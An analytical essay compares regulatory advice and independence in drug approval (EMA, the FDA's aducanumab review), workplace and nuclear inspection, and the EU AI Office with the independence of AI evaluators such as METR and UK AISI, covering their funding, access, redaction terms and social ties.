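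The companies that ignored the advice may have been weaker in other ways. Regnström (2017), in *Scientific advice and its impact on marketing authorisation application reviews*, notes that larger companies both seek advice and comply with it more often. In an analysis of applications decided between 2004 and 2007, they also had about three times the odds of success. Compliance was still associated with success after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but the estimate was very imprecise, with the odds somewhere between 2 and 111 times as high for companies that complied. Small companies with drugs for rare diseases comply less often, perhaps because they can't find enough patients for the trial the EMA would like.

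Asking for advice made much less difference than following it. Hofer and colleagues report that, across all 232 applications, 74% of companies that had sought advice succeeded, compared with 70% of those that hadn't. That gap could easily be due to chance. It could also hide a real benefit if the companies that sought advice had harder cases, and some evidence suggests they did. In *A Decade of Marketing Authorization Applications of Anticancer Drugs*, 18 of 96 applicants had not asked for advice, and most of their drugs were not new in their class, so those companies could copy trials that the EMA had already accepted.

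A deeper problem is that the EMA supplied both the advice and the measure of success. As Regnström says, the advice reflects the standards the agency's committee will later apply. A company that follows it is therefore more likely to satisfy the committee, whether or not the trial reveals more about the drug. Applications from companies that followed the advice also drew about half as many major objections, 5.2 on average against 9.6, but the same committee raised them. To show that advice improves evidence, independent experts would need to rate the trials without knowing which companies had been advised. The same caution applies when an AI developer adopts a reviewer's suggestions and then gets a better review from that reviewer.

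### How the FDA and Biogen worked on aducanumab

Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, is an antibody that removes amyloid plaque, a protein deposit found in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen stopped two large final-stage trials of the drug in March 2019 because an independent committee had found that they were unlikely to succeed, but the FDA approved the drug in June 2021. Staff of two US House committees spent 18 months investigating what happened in between and published their findings in *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022).

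At a conference in the spring of 2019, Biogen's head of research told Billy Dunn, director of the FDA's neuroscience office, about findings from the stopped trials. Dunn suggested a formal meeting. At that meeting, in June, the FDA and Biogen agreed to analyse the data together, although the FDA's minutes described the data as "incomplete, complicated, and partially discordant". Over the next year they had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges.

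This went well beyond advice on trial design, because the trials were over and FDA staff were helping the company find out whether the results could support an application that the FDA would then judge. The EMA doesn't allow companies to ask for advice on that question.

FDA statisticians doubted the results from early on. In September 2019, one of them told colleagues that the evidence didn't meet the legal standard for effectiveness. Around October, after the statisticians had raised concerns, the working group stopped inviting them to its meetings.

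In November 2020 the FDA asked a panel of outside experts for advice on Biogen's drug aducanumab. The FDA and the company normally write separate briefing documents for such a panel, but this time they wrote one together, which the FDA had done only nine times before, always for cancer drugs. Biogen could see the FDA's responses in draft, and FDA staff once asked it to move a paragraph the FDA had written for its own response into the company's section. The FDA's statisticians received a draft two or three days before their comments were due. The FDA's own later review found that the document favoured the case for approval.

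None of the 11 experts on the panel recommended approval. An internal FDA council also responded unfavourably in April 2021. Three weeks later, the FDA told Biogen that it would consider accelerated approval, a route for serious diseases with few treatments. A drug can be approved this way without being shown to help patients if it has another measurable effect that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. For aducanumab, that effect was removing plaque. The FDA approved the drug on June 7 without asking the panel about this route, and three of the panel's members resigned.

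The FDA's internal review, completed a week before the approval, concluded that the early collaboration had been appropriate because patients badly needed a treatment. It accepted that the collaboration had "exceeded the norm in some respects" and that the joint document had been a mistake. The House committees' staff were more critical, finding no official record of at least 66 of the calls and email exchanges, so the total amount of contact is unknown. The internal review had also defended the collaboration on the grounds that Dunn thought one of the trials might be "a home run". The staff rejected this because the FDA had agreed to the joint work before anyone had done the analyses that could show whether he was right. They recommended, among other things, that the FDA record every substantive contact and set rules for joint briefing documents.

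The investigation can't establish that the close contact caused the approval. Patients and their families badly wanted a treatment, and Dunn might have reached the same view of the data on his own. The theory behind the drug also had some basis. In September 2022, Biogen and its partner Eisai announced that lecanemab, another antibody against amyloid, had slowed patients' decline in a trial of 1,795 people.

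The collaboration weakened the FDA's internal checks, because the staff who worked most closely with Biogen also influenced what the sceptics saw and when. The outside panel was less affected. Its members read a document that Biogen had helped to write and still didn't recommend approval, but they had no power to stop it. METR and Apollo also have no power to stop the release of an AI model they review. Other bodies acted on the doubts about Biogen's drug. Biogen earned just $3 million from it in 2021, and Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, decided to pay for it only for patients in approved studies.

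### Separating advisers from assessors

Before the FDA approved aducanumab, the European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, investigated the EMA's early contacts with companies. She was concerned about the risk of bias and about what the public could reasonably suspect. Her *Decision in strategic inquiry OI/7/2017/KR*, from July 2019, doesn't identify any drug that the EMA misjudged because of its earlier advice.

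When a company asks for advice, the EMA appoints two experts as coordinators to prepare the answer. When the company later applies for approval, two rapporteurs lead the assessment. In about 10% of the assessments in 2017 and 2018, one of the rapporteurs had earlier been a coordinator for the same drug, and in one case each year both had.

The EMA argued that large committees make the final decisions and that some fields have few qualified experts. Most of the national regulators and drug companies that responded to the inquiry agreed, and some said that using the same expert twice made assessments more consistent. Academics and civil society groups replied that an expert who had recommended a trial design might be reluctant to admit later that it was a poor one. The Ombudsman took this concern seriously, pointing out that coordinators and rapporteurs write the drafts that the committees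 discuss, so their views could strongly influence the debate.

The Ombudsman proposed that the EMA separate the two roles as far as possible and ensure that at least one rapporteur had played no prominent part in the advice. If the EMA had to use the same expert in both roles, she said, it should publish its reasons. She also proposed that it publish a log of its early contacts with each company, including the experts' names. The EMA agreed to all of this in November 2019, as Mezher (2019) reported in *EMA to Implement Ombudsman's Recommendations on Avoiding Bias*.

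Separating advisers from assessors has drawbacks. In *Challenges and ongoing initiatives towards better integrated EU scientific advice*, Gravanis, Berntgen and colleagues (2025), writing from inside the EMA and national regulators, consider it feasible but say that it takes careful management and enough staff, and that detailed knowledge of a drug's development is useful when assessing it. They also mention a stricter rule for medical devices. The law restricts certifiers from advising during development, much as American law restricts consulting by auditors. The Ombudsman's minimum of one assessor out of two who wasn't involved in the advice seems a sensible compromise, because it keeps the knowledge of the drug's development and adds someone with no advice to defend.

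### Tolerant, stigmatising and respectful inspectors

A regulator also has to decide how to treat a company that doesn't meet the standards. In *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (1994), Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite studied this in Australian nursing homes. They sorted inspection teams into three groups by the teams' attitude to homes that broke the rules, then looked at how the homes' compliance had changed by the next inspection.

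| Inspectors' attitude | Change in compliance |
|---|---|
| Disapproving but respectful | Significant improvement |
| Tolerant and understanding | Between the other two |
| Stigmatising | A drop about as large as the improvement under respectful inspectors |

Braithwaite calls the respectful approach "reintegrative shaming". The inspector makes clear that the conduct was wrong, doesn't treat the manager as a bad person, and drops the matter once the home has fixed the problem. On this evidence, tolerant inspectors got worse results than inspectors who criticized respectfully, but better results than hostile inspectors.

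The study is limited because inspectors differed in more than attitude, and the compliance scores depended on their own judgements. Inspectors' attitudes can also be a response to the homes. *Trust and Compliance* (Braithwaite, 1994), a companion study of 410 homes, found that inspectors' trust was associated with improved compliance, but also that inspectors acted more distrustfully towards homes at risk of slipping into poor care. The study of the three attitudes partly avoids this problem because the researchers interviewed inspectors about their attitude to inspection in general (Harris, 2006, *Reintegrative Shaming, Shame, and Criminal Justice*).

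Harris calls it probably the strongest support for Braithwaite's theory, but later tests in other settings gave mixed results. In one telephone survey, adults who had experienced more stigma said they were more likely to break the law, as the theory predicts. But those who had experienced more disapproval of the respectful kind were no less likely to do so. The evidence that stigma does harm is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence that respectful disapproval helps.

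METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic came close to respectful disapproval, since it called the evidence inadequate and told the company how to improve it. But nursing homes had to meet written standards, and inspectors came back to check. An AI reviewer's tone probably matters less if nobody returns to see whether the developer fixed the problem. *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, by Braithwaite and Makkai, drew on interviews with 410 nursing-home chief executives. It found some evidence that homes complied more when their executives thought inspectors would detect violations, but no evidence that the likelihood or severity of punishment affected compliance. The homes faced only a narrow range of penalties, so the study is weak evidence about the effect of very large fines.

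### Helping and enforcing in nuclear power and workplace safety

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses nuclear sites and can prosecute the companies that run them. Under its approach, which it calls "enabling regulation", inspectors and the company agree on the safety and security outcomes that matter most, then discuss early what might prevent the company from achieving them. This is especially useful at Sellafield, where old ponds and silos are full of nuclear waste and delay is itself dangerous.

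The company remains responsible for choosing a solution and showing that it is safe, so inspectors shouldn't end up judging a design of their own. ONR has also continued to prosecute, and in 2024 one of its cases led a court to fine Sellafield's operator £332,500 for cybersecurity failings. Still, the arrangement depends on inspectors being able to advise a company and later take enforcement action against it.

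The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) uses different people to advise employers and to inspect them. It funds a free consultation service, mainly for small businesses. State agencies and universities run the service separately from OSHA's inspections. The consultants look for hazards but can't issue fines, and they normally don't share their findings with inspectors. In return, the employer must agree to correct serious hazards by a set date. If it doesn't, the consultant refers the case for enforcement. The consultant's advice doesn't bind an inspector who visits later.

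An employer that suspects a problem can ask for help without risking a fine, provided it fixes what the consultant finds. But it can't use the service to keep a serious hazard secret indefinitely. A similar service for AI developers would need short deadlines, because a flaw in a widely used model could do a great deal of damage while the developer worked on it confidentially.

### The European AI Office

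The European Commission's AI Office both talks to AI developers about how to comply with the EU AI Act and helps enforce it. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" they pose. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

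A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign it agree to send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model the code covers. They also agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate each of these models, with two exceptions. A developer can skip the evaluation if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early for suitable evaluators and couldn't appoint any. The second exception could be used often, because few organizations can do this work, and the developer still chooses among them.

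The Act encourages discussion before enforcement. The AI Office can start a "structured dialogue" with a developer before it demands access to a model or the Commission orders changes. If the developer offers to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. The AI Office has also encouraged developers to talk to it informally while they are training a model.

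Developers have more reason to follow a regulator's advice than METR's. OpenAI could decline to give METR its criteria for "High" capability in gpt-oss, but it would risk a fine if it refused a formal demand from the Commission. The power to impose fines can also make developers less open. A developer that doubts its monitoring can ask UK AISI to attack the system and help repair it, but if the developer tells the AI Office, the admission might later count against it. The law requires developers to report serious incidents, but it can't easily make them share tentative concerns, which are often what a helpful reviewer most needs to hear.

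Developers may also follow the AI Office's suggestions too closely. If the office says that a certain test would be useful, the company's safest legal course is to run only that test. And officials who have approved a plan for testing a model would find it awkward to recommend fining the company for a poor plan.

The EMA's experience suggests some remedies. The AI Office could assign different staff to dialogue and enforcement, record every substantive contact, and publish the log once secrecy is no longer needed. The Act provides for a scientific panel of experts who must be independent of developers, and members who took no part in the dialogue could help lead any later evaluation, like the Ombudsman's fresh rapporteur. Bank supervisors, some of whom work inside the largest banks for long periods, also have to manage the risk of growing too close to the companies they judge.

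The EMA's rule against discussing results in advance would be harder to copy. The rule works because a drug company must later submit its results for a formal decision. The EU AI Act has no approval step before release, so a developer can discuss its results informally with the AI Office and then release the model. Unless the office opens a formal evaluation, that discussion may be the only official judgement the results receive. The office could at least state in writing whether it has assessed the results or only discussed them, so that the developer can't present an informal discussion as an approval.

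UK AISI can't fine a developer or block a release, so a company takes little legal risk by showing it a weak safeguard. It can also study finished models and report bad results without having to decide whether anyone broke the law. But a developer can ignore the institute's advice or withdraw its access. UK AISI resembles OSHA's consultants in these respects, but they can refer an employer who won't fix a serious hazard to inspectors with the power to act, while UK AISI has no enforcement branch to refer a developer to.

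## Can AI evaluators stay independent of the companies that give them access?

UK AISI and METR can examine unreleased models only because developers let them. A developer that can end the work at any time has some influence over the evaluators, even if it never threatens to. Money, friendships, the hope of a job at the company, and contracts that let the company edit the findings could also sway them.

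Most of the evidence is about METR, partly because METR has published so much about its own arrangements. An evaluator that disclosed less might look more independent than METR even if it wasn't.

### Where the money comes from

METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. UK AISI has also given it money, and it earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office on how to assess loss-of-control risks.

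METR doesn't seem to be short of money. The Audacious Project, a funding initiative, raised about $17 million for METR's work, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR's *Updates* reports commitments of around $71 million in the six months before August 2026. That is about $2 million for each of its roughly 35 employees, so METR could probably keep operating after a dispute with any one company.

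In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) links METR's donations to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI whose own main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving supported the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, and later funded a programme at the research organisation RAND that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but can't prove it.

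Anthropic's investors could influence METR this way only through two intermediaries, which makes it a weak means of influence. But METR's rule covers AI companies' employees and not their shareholders. METR could extend the rule to large shareholders and the foundations they fund, but it would lose some donors.

METR also accepts what it calls "significant free tokens" from AI companies, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Gyges regards this as payment in kind, because tokens are the main thing these companies sell. An evaluator has to run a model to test it, so some free use is hard to object to. For its other work, METR could pay the normal price, or at least publish the value of what each company gives it.

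Anthropic has much closer commercial ties with another of its evaluators. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that a team led by Faculty, the consulting firm Accenture's specialist AI business, would test its models and safeguards from the inside. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Anthropic's share is about 14 times what METR raised in those six months.

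*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation work directly, although Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better. Neither kind of funding is available yet. Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it appears to fail the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that an evaluator and a developer have no other significant business together. Anthropic's own criteria say that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in Anthropic or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could easily survive without the evaluation work, but it has staff who rely on Claude and clients who pay for help with using AI.

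### Access that a company can end

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models and a wide range of private information with METR for its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026. METR let any company withdraw silently at any point before the company approved the use of its private information in the report. METR says this offer was one result of its need to maintain good relations with companies to get access.

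The same need affected smaller decisions. METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies on safety or capabilities. It sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. A careful author would drop such a claim even if it were flattering, but METR may have demanded better evidence for criticism than for praise, and readers can't check whether it did.

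The option of leaving silently matters even if no company used it, because readers know that four companies finished but not whether any others started. METR gave each company a private report before asking it to approve anything, so a company could have read the findings and then left. Milgrom's sceptical buyer would assume the worst about every absent developer, which would be unfair to any that METR never invited.

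Over several rounds, silent exits could seriously distort the overall findings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten companies take part, METR's findings are bad for four of them, and two of those four leave. Readers would then see bad findings for two companies out of eight, or 25%, when the true share was 40%.

A reader commented on METR's summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". This was probably true in the spring of 2026. It has been less true of Anthropic since the autumn, because Anthropic has publicly promised to embed evaluators and has signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with independent ones. Ending METR's access would now embarrass the company. But Anthropic could keep its promise and still replace METR with an evaluator that asked fewer awkward questions.

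Government evaluators also depend on developers for access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on September 9 that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to UK AISI. Anthropic may have declined because the White House had asked developers to temporarily withhold new models from the institute, so the refusal isn't good evidence that Anthropic feared the results. It does show that an evaluator can lose access for reasons unrelated to its work.

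### Who controls what METR publishes

METR's freedom to publish has grown. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's lawyers reviewed the report, according to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what had been left out, including details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report METR had sent OpenAI. He said none of this had affected METR's conclusions.

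For METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, the companies gave up the right to approve publication. They saw a draft a week before publication and could still redact or anonymise their own private information. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, a judgement it admits was subjective. It also says that companies removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims, and that the text does not mark these removals.

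Anthropic's terms of October 2026 are better. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave METR's team equipment and space in its offices. According to the fullest account of the terms, Сизов's Ukrainian-language *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), the team has roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment.

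| Work | What the company could do | What METR could tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation, 2025 | Review the report through its lawyers | That the redactions had not affected its conclusions |
| *Frontier Risk Report*, spring 2026 | Redact or anonymise its own private information, or leave silently | Which redactions METR considered highly relevant |
| Embedded team at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Require redactions in narrow categories set beforehand, but not block publication | What it thinks of the redactions, including whether Anthropic was justified |

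The categories include customer data, legally privileged material and information about Anthropic's model architecture. Even a narrowly defined category can cover much of what matters, because the details of how a company builds its models are both trade secrets and evidence of how fast its research is moving. METR was at least free to tell readers about Anthropic's heavy redactions in November, which it might not have been a year earlier.

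The better terms also don't cover all of METR's work at Anthropic. Five days after Anthropic announced them, METR published Jurkovic and colleagues' review, which Anthropic had the right to veto. Judging METR's independence therefore requires checking the terms of each piece of work.

According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), its six levels of confidentiality also apply to information about its own funding, policy work and relationships with AI companies. There are good reasons for this, such as donors who want privacy, but outsiders may not see some of the facts they need to judge whether METR has a conflict of interest.

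### Friends, spouses and former colleagues

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. It works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges adds that Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Coefficient Giving whom METR thanked in some of its early work, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to stop assessing Anthropic if METR's staff had to be as independent as the law requires auditors to be.

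*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports two more connections. An Anthropic employee recently left to join METR, and one of the lead outside investigators of the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended, which answers the objection to the investigation itself. However, an auditor normally can't audit a company if their spouse sits on its board, so METR would need to consider the connection before assigning the same person to later work on OpenAI.

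METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its reports. AI companies and safety officials defend the overlap in staff between evaluators and developers by saying that the field has always been small and that people from frontier developers are well suited to judging models. This argument has some merit, since someone who has worked at Anthropic knows which records exist and which answers sound evasive. But that person may also have friends whose work is under review, and may own shares in the company.

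Staff moves from evaluators to AI companies seem more worrying than moves in the other direction, because an evaluator who hopes for a job at Anthropic has a reason to be agreeable now. The move that Curi reports was from a company to an evaluator. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period, which would address the hope of a job but not friendships between evaluators and company staff.

The experiments by Moore and colleagues suggest that people's loyalty depends more on whom they think they are working for than on personal contact. But the experiments are weak evidence about friendships and marriages, which are much stronger ties than an introduction in a laboratory.

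### Could METR be a check at all?

Gyges argues that METR couldn't check Anthropic even if it had no conflicts of interest, because METR is too small and has no authority. By Gyges's estimate, few of METR's 35 or so employees work directly on evaluating models, while Anthropic employs thousands of people. METR's staff also know that Anthropic can remove them if they cause trouble. Gyges would have preferred a contract that gave a real auditor enforceable powers of oversight, beyond the right to publish.

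METR has rejected the title of auditor. In an older statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability", and that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude was an informal pilot. The *Frontier Risk Report* similarly warns that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. These statements weaken Gyges's accusation that METR goes along with an inflated description of its role, though neither directly answers what Anthropic's chief executive said about METR in September.

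Gyges is right about authority, but the complaint about size is weaker because an evaluator doesn't have to watch everything a company does. Six people with access can focus on the few questions that matter most to the risk, as METR did in November when it questioned what Anthropic had said about its early-warning threshold. Gyges wrote in September, before METR's assessment appeared.

Gyges also suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to examine its conflicts of interest and publish the result. This would cost little and require no new access from any AI company.

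### Supervisors inside banks

When Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, he said the idea had a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Anthropic repeated the comparison in October. Gyges calls it a "malicious lie" because bank supervisors work for the government and have legal powers. Gyges overstates those powers by implying that supervisors can send bankers to prison, which takes a prosecutor and a court. But American supervisors can order a bank to change its practices, fine it and remove its executives, and the bank can't make them leave.

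Even where the comparison with bank supervision holds, it is less reassuring than it sounds. In 2009 William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors hadn't dealt with the risks that led to the financial crisis. Beim's team interviewed supervisors and concluded in a confidential report that they deferred too much to the banks, and so pursued problems less forcefully. One supervisor reported seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Supervisors needed information from the banks, and some believed avoiding confrontation would help them get it. Many were also afraid to contradict their superiors.

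Unlike those supervisors, METR's team at Anthropic has no legal powers or public salaries, and it depends at least as much as they did on friendly conversations with staff. So the banking precedent is good evidence that people on the inside learn more, but not that they will act on what they learn.

METR has one advantage over the bank supervisors in that it publishes its conclusions under its own name, and other researchers can criticise them. American law keeps bank examination results confidential, so a supervisor who softens a finding can expect no outsider to notice. Beim also recommended hiring people who would ask hard questions, even if they were disruptive. An evaluator could follow this advice by letting staff who disagree with a report publish their reasons in it.

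### Reasons to find danger

An evaluator can also benefit from finding problems. METR's stated mission is to provide evidence "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes", and people who already fear such mistakes are presumably more likely to donate. On September 30, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate about the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident and how to anticipate others. An evaluator that kept finding nothing would have less to tell senators and would find it harder to raise money. Some of its staff may also want stricter AI laws, and alarming findings help make the case for them.

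Kevin Bass (2026) made a much stronger accusation on social media. He claims that the foundation Good Ventures holds more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock and overwhelmingly finances a network of organisations including METR. He says the same funders also pay for journalism about the dangers of AI, and accuses them of selling both the problem and the solution. He also calls METR an evaluator on Anthropic's payroll, but METR takes no money from Anthropic. METR's published list of supporters doesn't name Good Ventures, though the list is incomplete.

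Bass's theory is hard to test because it fits almost any finding. If METR reported little danger, it could be protecting the stock's value, and if it reported a lot, it could be creating hype. The narrower point, that the same donors may support both evaluators and campaigns for regulation, deserves an answer, which evaluators could give by publishing a full list of their large donors.

Curi reports a more common complaint that some evaluators, including individuals at METR, have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people who worry about AI catastrophes. Some White House officials and AI executives also consider the existing safety groups too close to the leading AI companies.

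A shared outlook probably affects which questions evaluators ask more than which answers they give. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 covered only catastrophic risks from the model's autonomy, leaving out misuse, weapons and persuasion. This was a reasonable division of labour, but if most evaluators come from the same community, they may all neglect the same things. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations don't measure how often models create software vulnerabilities or how much their responses vary. His firm evaluates AI systems for clients, so he has an interest in saying this, but these are useful questions.

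METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low or very low, so it doesn't seem determined to raise the alarm. Its emphasis could still be biased, though, and those verdicts don't show what it would have written if its donors had been indifferent to AI risk. A better test would be for outsiders to collect errors in METR's published work and check whether most of them exaggerate or understate danger. Mostly exaggerated danger would suggest a bias towards alarm, while mostly understated danger would suggest that METR may be too close to the companies.

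Evaluators from outside the effective altruism community can also have conflicts of interest. Accenture and Booz Allen have fewer obvious ties to that community than METR does, but both earn money from clients who use AI. A developer choosing between them and METR is partly choosing between commercial and social ties.

### What the remedies would cost

| Remedy | What it would weaken | Cost in access or expertise |
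|---|---|---|
| Several reviewers | The influence of one evaluator's friendships and outlook | More of the developer's time, and more people who know its secrets |
| Rotation | Loyalties that grow over months | Each new team has to learn the developer's systems |
| Pooled funding | A developer's power to reward a lenient evaluator | Little, if the people who run the pool can recognise good evaluators |
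| Legal right of access | The threat of ending access | Employees may volunteer less |
| Duty to disclose redactions | Editing that readers can't see | Very little, though the position of a gap can reveal something |

Adding reviewers helps much less if they think alike and so miss the same problems. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. This group is more varied than several nonprofits with the same donors would be. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would make it easier to see where the evaluators disagree.

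Rotation uses a lot of evaluators' time, which is scarce while so few people can do the work. If a team needs two months to understand a developer's systems and leaves after six, it spends a third of its time learning. With a two-year term, that falls to a twelfth, but the team has longer to form friendships with the developer's staff. Replacing one or two members at a time would keep most of the team's knowledge. METR could also exchange staff with the other evaluators working at OpenAI, if the companies' confidentiality rules allowed it.

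Pooled funding was part of the reform that made Gujarat's pollution auditors more honest, and Anthropic could start such a pool without waiting for a government. Anthropic's planned investment with Accenture is at least $200 million a year, more than METR would raise in a year at its 2026 rate. A pool would help Accenture much more than METR, which already operates without the companies' money. METR needs the companies to give it access, which a pool can't provide.

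A legal right of access would reduce that dependence, but Beim's findings suggest that some would remain. A law can compel a company to hand over documents and models, but it can't easily make an engineer mention a vague worry informally. One compromise is to give evaluators a legal right to formal records and leave informal access to agreement. Until such a law exists, a contract could require a developer to give several months' notice before it removes an evaluator.

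The duty to disclose redactions should come first because it is a small burden. In her letter to MPs about METR's November assessment, White (2026) called the loss of verifiability "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess". Outsiders could assess that trade-off too if every report included the category and approximate length of each redaction and whether the evaluator's conclusions depended on the missing text. The duty should also cover withdrawals, so that an evaluator can always name a developer that started an assessment and didn't finish it.
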